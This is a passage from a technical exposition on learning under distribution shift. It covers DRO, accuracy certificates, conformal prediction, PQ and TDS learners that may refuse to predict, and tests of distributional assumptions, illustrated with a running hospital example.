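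The choice of distance determines which shifts the method covers. An f-divergence compares the probabilities of each record under two distributions. Around a finite training set, this usually means that Q can only reweight the existing records. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that records must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose B's blood pressure monitors read two points too high. Under an f-divergence, the hospitals may count as completely different because they share few exact records, but the Wasserstein distance between them is at most 2.

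One version of DRO that reweights records allows Q to count any patient up to ten times as much as before. The worst case then puts all the weight on the 10% of patients with the highest losses. This quantity, the average loss over the worst cases, is known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Consider two rules and 100 patients:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of 90 patients | 0.1 | 0.3 |
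| Loss on each of the other 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Average loss | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 1.5 | 0.6 |

ERM picks rule 1 and DRO picks rule 2. Apart from sampling error, rule 2 has an average loss of at most 0.6 at any hospital whose patients resemble some group that makes up at least 10% of A's patients. The group doesn't have to be specified in advance.

Searching over all possible weights for every candidate rule would be slow. A dual form replaces the search with a single number t:

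worst case = min over t of [t + 10 × average of max(loss − t, 0)]

The right-hand side is never too small because each loss equals t plus its excess over t, and no patient's excess counts more than ten times. Replacing negative excesses with zero can only raise the total. The two sides are equal when t is the boundary between the worst 10% and the rest. For rule 2, t = 0.3 gives 0.3 + 10 × (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.6. The learner can minimize the right-hand side over t and θ together, which is a convex problem if the loss is convex in θ.

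The dual form for the Wasserstein distance puts a price γ on moving patients:

min over γ ≥ 0 of [γr + average over records zᵢ of max over z of (loss at z − γ · distance from z to zᵢ)]

For each patient, the inner maximum finds the most damaging change after paying for the distance. This is a hard problem for a large neural network. For linear rules, it has a simple solution when only the inputs can move. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, use the following form for losses such as the logistic loss:

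worst case = average loss + r · ζ · ‖w‖

where w is the vector of weights in the rule and ζ is the steepest slope of the loss. Moving a patient by one unit changes the score by at most ‖w‖, and so the loss by at most ζ‖w‖. With r = 0.1, ζ = 1 and ‖w‖ = 2, the worst case is 0.2 above the average. Penalizing large weights is a standard way to prevent overfitting, so many ordinary models already solve a DRO problem of this kind for some radius. With a squared loss, however, the worst case is infinite for every radius above zero, because moving a tiny fraction of the patients very far costs little on average and does unlimited damage.

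DRO has uses well beyond tabular data, including preference training for language models.

### Certificates for a finished model

Some guarantees apply to a model after training and limit how much accuracy it can lose. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, do this by adding random changes to each input before the model sees it. If B's distribution is within Wasserstein distance ε of A's, then

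|accuracy at A − accuracy at B| ≤ ψ(ε)

The function ψ bounds how easily one can tell two inputs apart after the random changes, given the distance between them. The proof pairs each shifted image with an original that has the same label. After the random changes, the two images have overlapping distributions, so the model's accuracy on them can differ by at most the fraction that doesn't overlap. Because ψ is concave, the average difference in accuracy over all pairs is at most ψ(ε). For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) is erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function.

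Kumar and colleagues applied this to a neural network for CIFAR-10. In their measure of color shift, doubling the intensity of one color channel relative to the others is a shift of size 1. With σ = 10, an average shift of this size can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

For changes of hue, they rotated each image's colors by a random angle around the full color circle. After this rotation, an image and a hue-shifted version of it have exactly the same distribution, so ψ is zero. The certified accuracy was 87.9% for hue changes of any size. A similar method, which keeps one randomly chosen color channel, certified 87.1% for color shifts of any size. Calculating a certificate took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, and the certificate held with 99.9% confidence.

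These figures apply only to the specified transformation. The labels must stay the same, and the new images must be recolored versions of images from the original distribution. A photograph of a different kind of dog is infinitely far away under the color distance. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such fixed distances may not suit changes in weather or facial expressions. The same theorem also covers an attacker who alters images within a limited average distance, leaving some unchanged so that others can be altered more.

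Weber and colleagues certify an unmodified model and need only its measured error. They use the Hellinger distance ρ, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

ρ² = ½ Σ (√p(z) − √q(z))²

The sum is over all possible examples z, and p and q are their probabilities at A and B. If the model's error at A is e, its error at B is at most

e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(ρ²(2 − ρ²))√(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)

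as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √e. The proof treats the square roots of the two distributions as vectors of length 1. The Hellinger distance fixes the angle between them, and the angle limits how much any average can change.

Suppose the error at A is 5% and the share of patients who return rises from 10% to 20%, with nothing else changing. Then ρ is about 0.1, and the certificate guarantees an error of at most 12.9%. The error under this particular shift could reach at most 10%, if all the mistakes were on returning patients. The certificate is looser because it covers every other shift of the same size, including changes in the labeling rule. At ρ = 0.3, the guaranteed limit rises to 37%.

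Weber and colleagues calculated certificates for large image models on ImageNet and for language models on restaurant reviews and sentence pairs. They generated 100,000 random label shifts for CIFAR-10 and the reviews. The certificates held but were clearly above the measured errors. They were quite tight on mixtures of the original and color-swapped digits. If a model classifies every original image correctly and every swapped one incorrectly, the formula gives its exact error.

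The largest practical obstacle is finding ρ. For a pure covariate shift, unlabeled records would in principle be enough to estimate it, but Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data as largely an open problem.

### Prediction intervals under shift

Conformal prediction gives a range of answers instead of a bound on a model's error. Suppose a model predicts length of stay, and the hospital measures the model's error in days on 99 of A's patients who were not in the training set. The hospital takes the 90th smallest error and extends every new prediction by that many days in each direction. The error for a new patient from A is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the interval contains the true length of stay at least 90% of the time. This requires no assumption about the model or the shape of D.

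Under covariate shift, the weighted version counts each measured error in proportion to its record's importance weight. If the weights are correct, the 90% guarantee also holds for B.

The guarantee weakens if the weights are wrong. Suppose the model is always within 3 days for patients under 80, while its errors for older patients are spread evenly between 3 and 13 days. The hospital believes that 20% of B's patients are over 80. To cover 90% of patients, it must cover half of the older ones, so it chooses a margin of 8 days. If 60% of B's patients are actually over 80, the intervals cover only 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70% of patients. The correct margin would have been about 11.3 days. In general, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between B's real mix of patients and the mix implied by the weights.

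Large weights can make an interval uninformative even if the weights are exact. In the earlier example, a new patient over 90 has a weight of 200, while 1,000 of A's patients have a total weight of about 1,000. The new patient has about 17% of the combined weight. Since the method cannot rule out an arbitrarily large error for this patient, it returns an infinitely wide interval. Weights also can't correct a change in the labeling rule, such as a new discharge policy at B.

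### Nobody knows the right radius

DRO and the certificates for finished models depend on a limit on the size of the shift. A hospital without outcomes from B has little basis for choosing that limit. If it is too small, the guarantee does not cover B. If it is too large, DRO may produce a rule that protects against implausible shifts and does worse on ordinary patients.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, put this tradeoff into a bound. The extra loss at B, compared with the best possible rule there, is at most

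L · (distance from B to the nearest distribution that the radius covers) + penalty(r) + terms that do not depend on r

where L limits how fast the loss can change as a record moves. A larger radius reduces the first term and increases the penalty. Setting r to zero gives ordinary ERM, whose bound grows in proportion to the full distance between A and B.

A smaller first term doesn't always mean a better rule. In an example from the same paper, the loss is |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1 and z is always 1 in training. ERM chooses x = 1, and so does DRO for every radius below 1. If z is 1.3 in use, both have a loss of 0.3, although a better choice of x would have had none.

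One reply to the objection is to choose an acceptable loss instead of a radius. Robust satisficing, a method from 2023, asks for an acceptable average loss τ and finds the rule with the smallest k such that, for every distribution Q,

loss under Q ≤ τ + k · (Wasserstein distance from the training data to Q)

With τ = 0.3 and k = 0.5, a shift of size 0.2 can raise the loss to at most 0.4. A hospital can probably name an acceptable loss more easily than a distance, but it still needs to know the distance to find out what the formula guarantees at B. In their analysis, Li, Mao and colleagues favor DRO when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't. Robust satisficing can do better when the hospital knows the direction but has seriously underestimated the size. They tested this on inventory problems, where planners might know that demand will rise but not by how much.

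The hospital can also calculate how large a shift the model can tolerate. With 5% error at A, Weber and colleagues' bound stays below 10% up to a Hellinger distance of about 0.068. That corresponds to the share of returning patients rising from 10% to about 16%, and doctors may be able to judge whether a larger change is likely. They may also be able to judge the limit used in the version of DRO based on the worst 10%, because that limit is the size of a group of patients.

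Data from other hospitals can also help in choosing the radius. With data from five hospitals, researchers could leave out each hospital in turn and see which radius would have protected it. This assumes that B differs from A about as much as the five differ from one another. Validation on A's own patients can't replace this comparison, because it involves no shift.

### Outliers and shift together

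DRO can make corrupted data more harmful because it gives extra weight to records with high losses, and false records often have high losses. A filter would try to remove these false records. Suppose an insider replaces five of the 90 easy patients in the earlier example with false records on which rule 2 has a loss of 10. The rule's average loss rises from 0.33 to about 0.82, but its average over the worst 10%, which this version of DRO emphasizes, rises from 0.6 to 5.3.

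Some earlier methods enlarged the set of distributions to cover both the corruption and the shift. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas criticize the best-known method of this kind because its error bound grows with the number of measurements. They also prove that when the shift shrinks to zero, the method becomes a variant of CVaR, so it isn't robust to false training records even when A and B have the same patients.

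Their own method treats the two problems separately. It allows bounded contamination of A's records at rate η, and B may then differ from A's clean distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to r. For linear rules, the norm penalty accounts for the shift, so the algorithm only has to minimize an average loss over corrupted records, which it does in small steps. Each step that updates the rule requires the average of the clean inputs, each multiplied by a number of limited size. The algorithm estimates this average with a robust mean estimator, such as a spectral filter. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas prove that clean data remain suitable for filtering after any such multiplication, so the same argument works at every step.

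The resulting rule has a worst-case loss within O(‖w\*‖σζ√η) of the best possible, where w\* is the best rule's weight vector and σ² bounds the variance of the clean inputs in every direction. About d/η records are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the error does not grow with d. At η = 5%, √η is about 0.22, so the guarantee is fairly weak unless the constants are small. The guarantee also requires a convex loss with bounded slope, and it covers shifts in B's inputs but not in their labels.

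Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, extend DRO to neural networks with corrupted data. Their training loss has separate settings for the fraction of poisoned records, the size of small changes to each test input, and sampling error. If the real corruption stays within these settings, the training loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the test loss. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with settings chosen using validation data, the method outperformed standard adversarial training and voting among models trained on separate parts of the data. The guarantee assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the clean training data, apart from the small changes to each input, so it does not cover a hospital with a different mix of patients.

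## Learners that may refuse to predict under distribution shift

DRO and the certificates for finished models need a limit on how much hospital B differs from hospital A, which is usually unknown. A different approach makes no assumption about who B's patients are, but allows the learner to refuse to predict. In its simplest form, it assumes only that one rule in the class gives the correct label for every patient at both hospitals.

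Researchers study two kinds of learners that may refuse to predict. In PQ learning, the system can refuse to predict for individual patients. In TDS learning (testable learning with distribution shift), it either predicts for all of B's patients or refuses them all.

### What the definitions require

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced PQ learning, named after P, the training distribution, and Q, the test distribution. In one of its examples, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19.

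A PQ learner receives A's labeled records and B's unlabeled ones. It outputs a rule h and a selector, which decides for each possible record whether to accept it and use h's prediction. If f is the correct rule, the following must both hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

Pr_D′[h(x) ≠ f(x) and the selector accepts x] ≤ ε

Pr_D[the selector refuses x] ≤ ε

(The original definition limits the sum of the two probabilities to ε.) A learner that refuses everyone makes no mistakes at B, but it violates the second condition because it also refuses all of A's patients.

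The second condition limits refusals at A because no fixed limit on refusals at B is possible. If A treats only patients under 65 and B only older ones, the learner may have to refuse all of B's patients. But the share it refuses at B exceeds the share at A by at most the total variation distance between the hospitals. With ε = 2% and a distance of 10%, it refuses at most 12% of B's patients.

The first condition counts mistakes as a share of all B's patients, including those the selector refuses. With ε = 2%, a learner could meet this condition while refusing 96% of B's patients and being wrong about half of the rest. The hospital would at least notice the refusals, because it can count them without knowing the patients' outcomes.

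A TDS learner must be sound and complete for a fixed training distribution D and any test distribution D′. Soundness means that if the learner accepts, its rule h errs on at most ε of B's patients. Completeness means that the learner accepts if D′ = D, so a learner that always rejects violates it. Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

If no rule is perfect, the soundness guarantee allows an error of up to O(λ) + ε, where λ is again the lowest total error that any single rule achieves across the two hospitals. Klivans and colleagues (2023) prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable.

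Any PQ learner can also serve as a TDS learner. The hospital measures the share of B's patients that the selector refuses, and accepts h if that share is at most 2ε. Apart from sampling error, h then errs on at most 3ε of B's patients, even if it is wrong about everyone the selector refused. If B's patients resemble A's, the selector refuses at most ε of them, so the hospital accepts h.

### Finding rules that disagree

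Goldwasser and colleagues also gave the first PQ algorithm, called Rejectron:

1. Use ERM to find a rule h that fits all of A's records.
2. Among the other rules that fit all of A's records, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most patients in B's sample, ignoring those already refused.
3. If they disagree on at most a fraction ε of B's sample, stop.
4. Otherwise, refuse every patient on whom h and c disagree, and go back to step 2.

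In each round, the algorithm refuses more than a fraction ε of B's sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The correct rule f fits all of A's records, so it is always a candidate for c. So when the algorithm stops, the accepted patients on whom h and f disagree make up at most a fraction ε of B's sample. The selector never refuses any of A's training records, because h and c agree on all of them, so it is unlikely to refuse many new patients from A.

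With n records from each hospital and a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron refuses at most a share ε\* of A's patients and errs on at most 2ε\* of B's, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For halfspaces over 20 measurements and δ = 0.01, the limits are 4.9% and 9.9% with a million records from each hospital, and 41% and 83% with 10,000 from each. For some classes, provably no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than a constant and logarithmic factors. Without shift, the error of ERM falls much faster, roughly like d/n.

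The algorithm needs B's records to decide whom to refuse. An adversary could find one ordinary-looking record that h gets wrong and fill the test set with near-copies of it. If the learner knows nothing about the distribution of A's inputs, it can't rule out this attack in advance, but it can detect the cluster once it sees the test set. One version of Rejectron's guarantee covers an adversary who chooses the test inputs after seeing h.

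Goldwasser and colleagues tested this idea on images of eight handwritten letters. They trained on lowercase letters and built two test sets, each half ordinary lowercase images. The rest of the first set was capitals, and the rest of the second was 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified image per letter, each with a single pixel slightly altered.

SelectiveNet, an existing system that decides what to refuse without seeing the test set, did well on the capitals, refusing 45.9% of them and getting 0.8% of the rest wrong. On the near-copies, it refused 24.0% and got 76.8% of the rest wrong. A simplified, one-round variant of Rejectron, without its theoretical guarantee, refused whatever a second classifier could tell apart from the training images. It had low error on both test sets and refused few ordinary letters. The efficient algorithms that followed have proofs and theoretical running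 times but no comparable experiments.

Rejectron is efficient only if ERM is. To find c, it runs ERM on many copies of A's records, labeled with h's predictions, together with B's remaining records, labeled with the opposite of h's predictions. These labels may contradict one another, in which case ERM for halfspaces is NP-hard.

### A test for halfspaces

Klivans and colleagues (2023) avoid general ERM by assuming that A's inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution. In the simplest case, each patient has two measurements, A's patients are spread evenly in all directions around the center, and the boundary is a straight line through the center.

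Two such boundaries at an angle of θ radians disagree about the patients in the two opposite wedges between them, which cover a fraction 2θ/2π = θ/π of all directions. If the angle is 0.0314 radians, or 1.8 degrees, the boundaries disagree on 1% of A's patients. But if all of B's patients are in the wedges, a rule that is 99% accurate at A could be wrong about every patient at B.

The test uses the same geometry. If the learned boundary errs on at most 1% of A's patients, the correct boundary is at most 0.0314 radians away. The uncertain region consists of the wedges on both sides of the learned boundary, which contain 2% of A's patients. Outside this region, every plausible boundary gives the same answer, so the learned boundary must be right.

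The hospital can therefore take 1,000 of B's patients and reject if more than 40 are in the uncertain region. If B's patients resemble A's, about 20 should be in the region, and there would almost never be more than 40 by chance. If 30 are in the region, the hospital accepts, and the learned rule errs on at most 3% of this sample. If 400 are, the hospital rejects, although the learned rule may be right about all 400.

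The same calculation gives a PQ learner. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the selector can refuse any patient in the uncertain region. The selector does not need B's records, because the assumption about A's inputs already limits how many of A's patients it will refuse.

With more measurements, the uncertain region grows because the boundary can tilt in more directions. For 20 Gaussian measurements, a boundary with 1% error leaves about 11% of A's patients in the region. Reducing this to 2% requires a boundary with about 0.18% error. For a fixed share of patients in the region, the allowed error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements, so the running time remains polynomial.

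A second test checks each plausible boundary separately. The region where some plausible boundary disagrees with the learned one may contain 11% of patients, even though no single boundary disagrees on more than 1%. The test checks low-order moments of B's data (averages of products of a few measurements), which can prove that no nearby boundary disagrees with the learned one on too many of B's patients. It works for log-concave inputs and doesn't need a perfect rule. It also accepts some harmless shifts, since B's inputs can follow any log-concave distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. But its sample bound, d⁴/(θ²δ), is about 16 billion patients for d = 20, θ = 0.0314 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants.

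### When nearly all the training labels are the same

A boundary far from the center is harder to learn. Suppose patients return only if a weighted score is more than 4 standard deviations above its average. About one in 30,000 of A's patients score that high, so 10,000 records may include nobody who returned, in which case a learner could infer almost nothing about the weights from them. Predicting that nobody returns would almost always be correct at A, but all of B's patients could be beyond the boundary.

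The learner can rule this out by comparing moments. In standard units, the average fourth power of a Gaussian score is 3. If every weighted score at B also has this average, at most 3/4⁴ = 1.2% of B's patients can be more than 4 units from the center in any given direction. The prediction "nobody returns" is then wrong for at most 1.2% of them, whatever the true weights are. The averages of all products of up to four measurements determine the fourth moments in every direction, so the learner can check these averages instead of each direction separately. For 20 measurements, there are about 10,600 such products.

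Klivans and colleagues combine the two methods. If A's records include enough patients with each label, the learner estimates the boundary and checks the uncertain region. If not, it predicts the common label and checks moments up to a degree proportional to log(1/ε).

For other classes, matching moments alone can be enough. The learner fits a polynomial p to A's outcomes and accepts if B's moments are close to A's. The proof uses sandwiching polynomials, which bound the correct rule from above and below. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If p is close to the sandwiching polynomials at A, and the moments match, then p is also close to them at B, and therefore to the correct rule, which lies between them.

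Klivans and colleagues prove that TDS learning of monotone rules over d yes-or-no features takes time exponential in d, whereas ordinary learning takes time exponential in about √d.

### Tolerating small shifts

A moment test can reject B because of rare patients who have almost no effect on the error there. For example, if one patient in 10,000 has a laboratory value 100 units from the center, the average fourth power rises from 3 to about 10,000.

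Goel and colleagues solve this by filtering B's records before deciding. Their filter, like the polynomial filter for corrupted data, searches for low-degree polynomials whose average square is much larger among B's patients than among A's. It then removes the patients whose values exceed a threshold. This works even if all of B's patients are outliers.

The learner accepts if the filter removes few patients. It tolerates a total variation distance proportional to ε, so the single extreme patient no longer causes a rejection. The thresholds also give a selector for new patients, so for many classes this is the first PQ method that is efficient in the number of measurements.

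The table gives running times for Gaussian inputs at A, except for decision trees, where the inputs are uniformly distributed yes-or-no features.

| Rules | Is a perfect rule required? | TDS | PQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace through the center | Yes | polynomial in d and 1/ε | polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any halfspace | Yes | d^O(log(1/ε)) | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Any halfspace | No | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
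| Intersection of k halfspaces | No | d^Õ(k⁶/ε²) | d^Õ(k⁶/ε⁴) |
| Decision tree of size s | No | d^O(log(s/ε)) | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

When no rule is perfect, refusing individual patients takes an enormous amount of computation. At ε = 0.1, the exponent in the running time for a single halfspace is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Checking one rule at a time

The ordinary discrepancy is hard to compute because it compares every pair of rules in the class. A localized version only compares the learned rule h with each of the others. In 2024, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and others found an efficient test for it, which Stavropoulos describes. For every product of up to ℓ measurements, the test multiplies the product by h's prediction and compares the average at A with the average at B. These averages are called Chow parameters. If the Chow parameters at A and B all match closely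 enough, h's error at B is at most its error at A plus λ + O(ε).

The test uses only h's predictions, so h can be any model, including a neural network. But the bound is useful only if some rule in the class has low error at both hospitals, and the class must have sandwiching polynomials of degree ℓ under A's distribution.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to PQ learning. The filter splits the patients into those h predicts will return and those it predicts will not. For each group, it limits how much larger the average of any nonnegative low-degree polynomial can be at B than at A. Together with the sandwiching polynomials, this limits h's false alarms in the first group and its missed cases in the second.

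Because the filter uses h's predictions, it needs only a weaker form of sandwiching. Goel and colleagues need the average squared gap between the two polynomials to be small, while Chandrasekaran and colleagues need only the average gap to be small. When the inputs are log-concave and the error and refusal rates are fixed, the new method takes polynomial time to learn rules that combine a constant number of halfspaces, which no earlier PQ method did efficiently. For rules that predict "return" if any of s combinations of yes-or-no features is present, the exponent in the running time falls from about √s to log² s.

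If the learner may refuse a share q of A's patients, the new limit on its error at B is

λ_B + (λ_A + opt_A)/q + ε

where λ_A and λ_B are the errors at A and B of the rule with the lowest total error, and opt_A is the lowest error of any rule at A. If all three are 1% and q = 10%, the limit is 21% plus ε. Allowing 20% refusals lowers it to 11%. Part of this cost is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the learner knows only that some rule errs on at most 2% of patients at each hospital, it can't in general keep both its refusals at A and its error at B below 5%.

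In 2025, Chandrasekaran, Klivans, Lee and Stavropoulos extended TDS learning to neural networks that predict a number, such as length of stay. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth, S-shaped activation function if A's inputs are bounded and hypercontractive, but deployed networks usually have many more layers.

### Turning one rejection into many refusals

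Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, if the learner must work for every training distribution. They show how to build a PQ learner from any such TDS learner, even though PQ learning seems much harder because the system has to decide which patients are unfamiliar.

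If the TDS learner accepts B's patients, the PQ learner uses its rule and refuses nobody. If it rejects them, we can use its behavior to help tell the two hospitals' patients apart. For example, a TDS learner might examine 1,000 unlabeled patients at a time, and accept 99% of the time if they come from A but only 49% if they come from B. If we start with 1,000 of A's patients and replace them one by one with B's, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more. We can then keep the other 999 patients fixed at that step and put a new patient in the remaining place. Whether the learner accepts the resulting group identifies the new patient's hospital slightly better than guessing does.

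The PQ learner combines many weak tests of this kind. It sends patients through a long series of them and sorts them into regions according to the results. It then runs the TDS learner again on the patients from A and B in each region. There are four possible outcomes:

- If the TDS learner accepts, the PQ learner uses its rule for that region.
- If almost all the patients come from B, it refuses everyone in the region.
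- If almost all come from A, it can predict anything, because few of B's patients are affected.
- Otherwise, it creates another weak test and divides the region further.

In each region that the PQ learner refuses, A's share of patients is at most ε times B's share, so the learner refuses at most a fraction ε of A's patients overall. At B, the rules it uses in accepted regions err on at most a fraction ε of the patients there, and the regions with almost none of B's patients add at most another ε, so its total error at B is at most 2ε.

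AdaBoost, a standard way to combine weak tests, would not work here because it reweights the patients in each round. If the TDS learner accepted a reweighted sample, its rule might still do badly on B's real patients. Dividing the patients into regions avoids this problem.

The construction is polynomial but far from practical. If the TDS learner uses m records, the series of tests can have about m² log(1/ε) steps. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 2.3 million, ignoring constants. The selector also has to rerun the TDS learner for each new patient. Because the selector is randomized, it may accept a patient on one run and refuse the same patient on another.

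### Hardness for halfspaces and a way around it

Earlier work had shown that PQ learning of halfspaces is probably intractable if nothing is known about A's inputs, so the equivalence implies the same for TDS learning. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that this holds even if no patient is close to the boundary. Without shift, a perfect halfspace is easy to learn for every distribution.

This is consistent with the efficient algorithms for Gaussian inputs. A Gaussian distribution restricted to a small region is no longer Gaussian, so a TDS learner designed for Gaussian data may fail inside the regions of the construction.

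A learner can avoid the hardness result by using label queries, which let it ask for the labels of inputs it chooses, before it sees any of B's patients. Klivans, Patel and colleagues use them to learn halfspaces efficiently under any training distribution. For a boundary through the center, the learner generates random inputs, asks for their labels and averages the inputs labeled positive. This average points approximately in the direction of the correct weights w.

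Suppose all records and weights are scaled to length 1, and the estimated weights are within 0.1 of the true weights w. Then any patient's estimated score is within 0.1 of the true score w·x. If the learner answers only when the estimated score is at least 0.2 from zero, its prediction must be right.

Most of A's patients might be closer to the boundary than this, so the learner first applies a Forster transform, a change of coordinates that moves a reasonable share of them away from the boundary. It handles those patients, transforms the others again, and repeats until at most a fraction ε of A's patients remain. A patient from B goes through the same steps, and the system refuses to predict if no step can classify that patient.

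A hospital could rarely use this method because nobody can observe whether an invented patient would have returned. The method is better suited to problems where an experiment or simulation can label any input.

### A stricter standard for imperfect rules

When no rule is perfect, the usual TDS guarantee allows an error of λ + opt_A + ε at B. In November 2026, Stavropoulos proposed a stricter condition called shift multiaccuracy. It requires that, for every rule f in the class,

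Pr_D′[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ (error of f at A) + ε

This resembles Blanc's condition for corrupted data. Here f's error at A limits how much h may differ from f, so h may differ widely only from rules that fit A's records badly.

In the earlier example of two rules that disagree only about the 10% of patients with identical records, each rule contradicts 5% of A's records. If B has the same mix of patients and h follows one rule, it disagrees with the other on 10% of B's patients, which violates the condition. If h instead tosses a coin for each patient in that 10%, it disagrees with each rule on 5% of B's patients, which the condition allows.

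Let f be the rule with the lowest total error. If h is wrong about a patient at B, either f is also wrong or the two disagree. So h's error at B is at most f's error at B plus f's error at A plus ε, which is λ + ε. If the best rule errs on 5% of patients at each hospital, this lowers the limit from 15% to 10%, plus ε. The condition doesn't involve B's outcomes, so the learner can work toward it directly. Stavropoulos also proves that this condition is exactly what a learner needs to guarantee λ + ε for all possible outcomes at B.

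For halfspaces and Gaussian inputs, a learner can meet the condition in time d^Õ(1/ε²), as under the old definition. A learner that meets the condition can also solve ordinary agnostic learning, with accuracy about √ε instead of ε, so a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) now applies to statistical query algorithms. The only known lower bound under the old definition, from *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), had an exponent that grows like log(1/ε).

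### Who gets refused

The patients a PQ learner refuses to predict for are likely to be those who were rare in A's data. If they already receive worse care, a system that works for everyone else could widen the gap. Goldwasser and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing commercial systems that guessed gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate for people with dark skin, probably because of unrepresentative training data. They say that PQ learning should not be used in such cases, and recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning at all.

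The limit on refusals gives a small group little protection because it applies to the average over all of A's patients. Suppose a group makes up 2% of A's patients and 30% of B's. With ε = 2%, the definition allows the learner to refuse every member of the group, even if h is right about all of them. B would then get no predictions for 30% of its patients.

Larger groups have some protection. If the group made up 20% of A's patients, the learner could refuse at most a tenth of them at the same ε. More generally, if a type of patient is at most Λ times as common at B as at A, refused patients of that type make up at most Λε of B's patients. In the first example, Λ is 15, so the limit is 30% of B's patients, which is the whole group.

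A hospital could make ε smaller. To keep the learner from refusing more than a tenth of a group that makes up 2% of A's patients, the hospital would need a refusal limit of 0.2%. For Rejectron, lowering the refusal limit from 2% to 0.2% without raising the error limit takes about ten times as many records, ignoring logarithmic factors. Collecting more records from the group itself would raise its share at A and also help the model learn to classify its members. Goldwasser and colleagues worry that the option to refuse could give developers an excuse not to collect those records.

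The error limit is also an average over all of B's patients, so if a group makes up 2% of them, the learner can accept everyone in that group, be wrong about every one, and still meet a 2% limit. TDS learning has the same weakness when it accepts. When it rejects, no patient at B gets a prediction, not even those who closely resemble A's. Hospitals whose patients differ most from A's are the most likely to go without predictions.

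Refusing may still be better than giving a wrong answer if a doctor then examines the patient. It is worse if the patient gets no decision, or if staff treat a refusal as suspicious. Before using the system, Hospital B can at least measure how often it refuses to predict for each group, because this requires only the patients' records and group membership. Measuring its error rate for each group would also require outcomes.

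## Which assumptions the guarantees need and which can be checked

Each of these guarantees depends on assumptions, and a hospital can check only some of them:

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Can the hospital check them? | If they are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The clean inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution, and at most a fraction η of the records are false | The first, with a trusted sample of inputs. Not η | The error can exceed the stated limit |
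| Partition-and-vote certificates | The attacker changes at most k records, and training is repeatable | Repeatability, but not k | The attacker may be able to change the prediction |
| DRO | B's distribution is within a distance r of A's | Partly. Unlabeled records bear on the inputs, but not on the labeling rule | The loss at B can exceed the calculated worst case |
| Conformal prediction | A's and B's patients are interchangeable, or the importance weights are right | Only as outcomes arrive from B | The intervals can miss more often than promised |
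| TDS learning | A's inputs follow a known distribution, and one rule fits both hospitals | The first, for some classes. Not the second | The learner can accept a rule that does badly at B |
| PQ learning | One rule fits both hospitals. Efficient versions also need a known distribution at A | The same as for TDS learning | The rule can be wrong about patients it accepts |

Most of these failures are silent. A filter still returns a rule when its assumptions are false, and a vote still produces a certificate.

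### Testing only what the learner needs

Many of the efficient algorithms assume Gaussian inputs. No finite sample can establish that the inputs are Gaussian, or even that they are close to Gaussian in total variation distance. It is possible to test whether d yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed, but detecting a total variation distance of ε from uniform takes about 2^(d/2)/ε² records. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^17 records.

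*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) avoids this problem by testing only the properties that the learning algorithm uses. Its framework, testable learning, concerns a single hospital with no shift. The algorithm receives A's labeled records and either rejects them or outputs a rule. If it accepts, the rule's error must be at most ε above that of the best rule in the class, whatever the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian, it must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

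For halfspaces, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard records with an extreme value on any measurement, and reject if there are too many of them.
2. Compute the average of every product of up to Δ measurements. Reject if any average differs noticeably from its Gaussian value.
3. Otherwise, fit a low-degree polynomial to the outcomes and predict with it.

Passing this test does not prove that the inputs are Gaussian. Suppose a laboratory value is 0 for two thirds of patients, √3 for a sixth and −√3 for a sixth. Its mean is 0, its average square is 1 and its average fourth power is 3, as for a standard Gaussian. A test of moments up to the fifth would accept it, although a Gaussian almost never produces any of these three exact values. Its sixth moment is 9 instead of 15, but for any Δ, some distribution on finitely many values matches every Gaussian moment up to order Δ.

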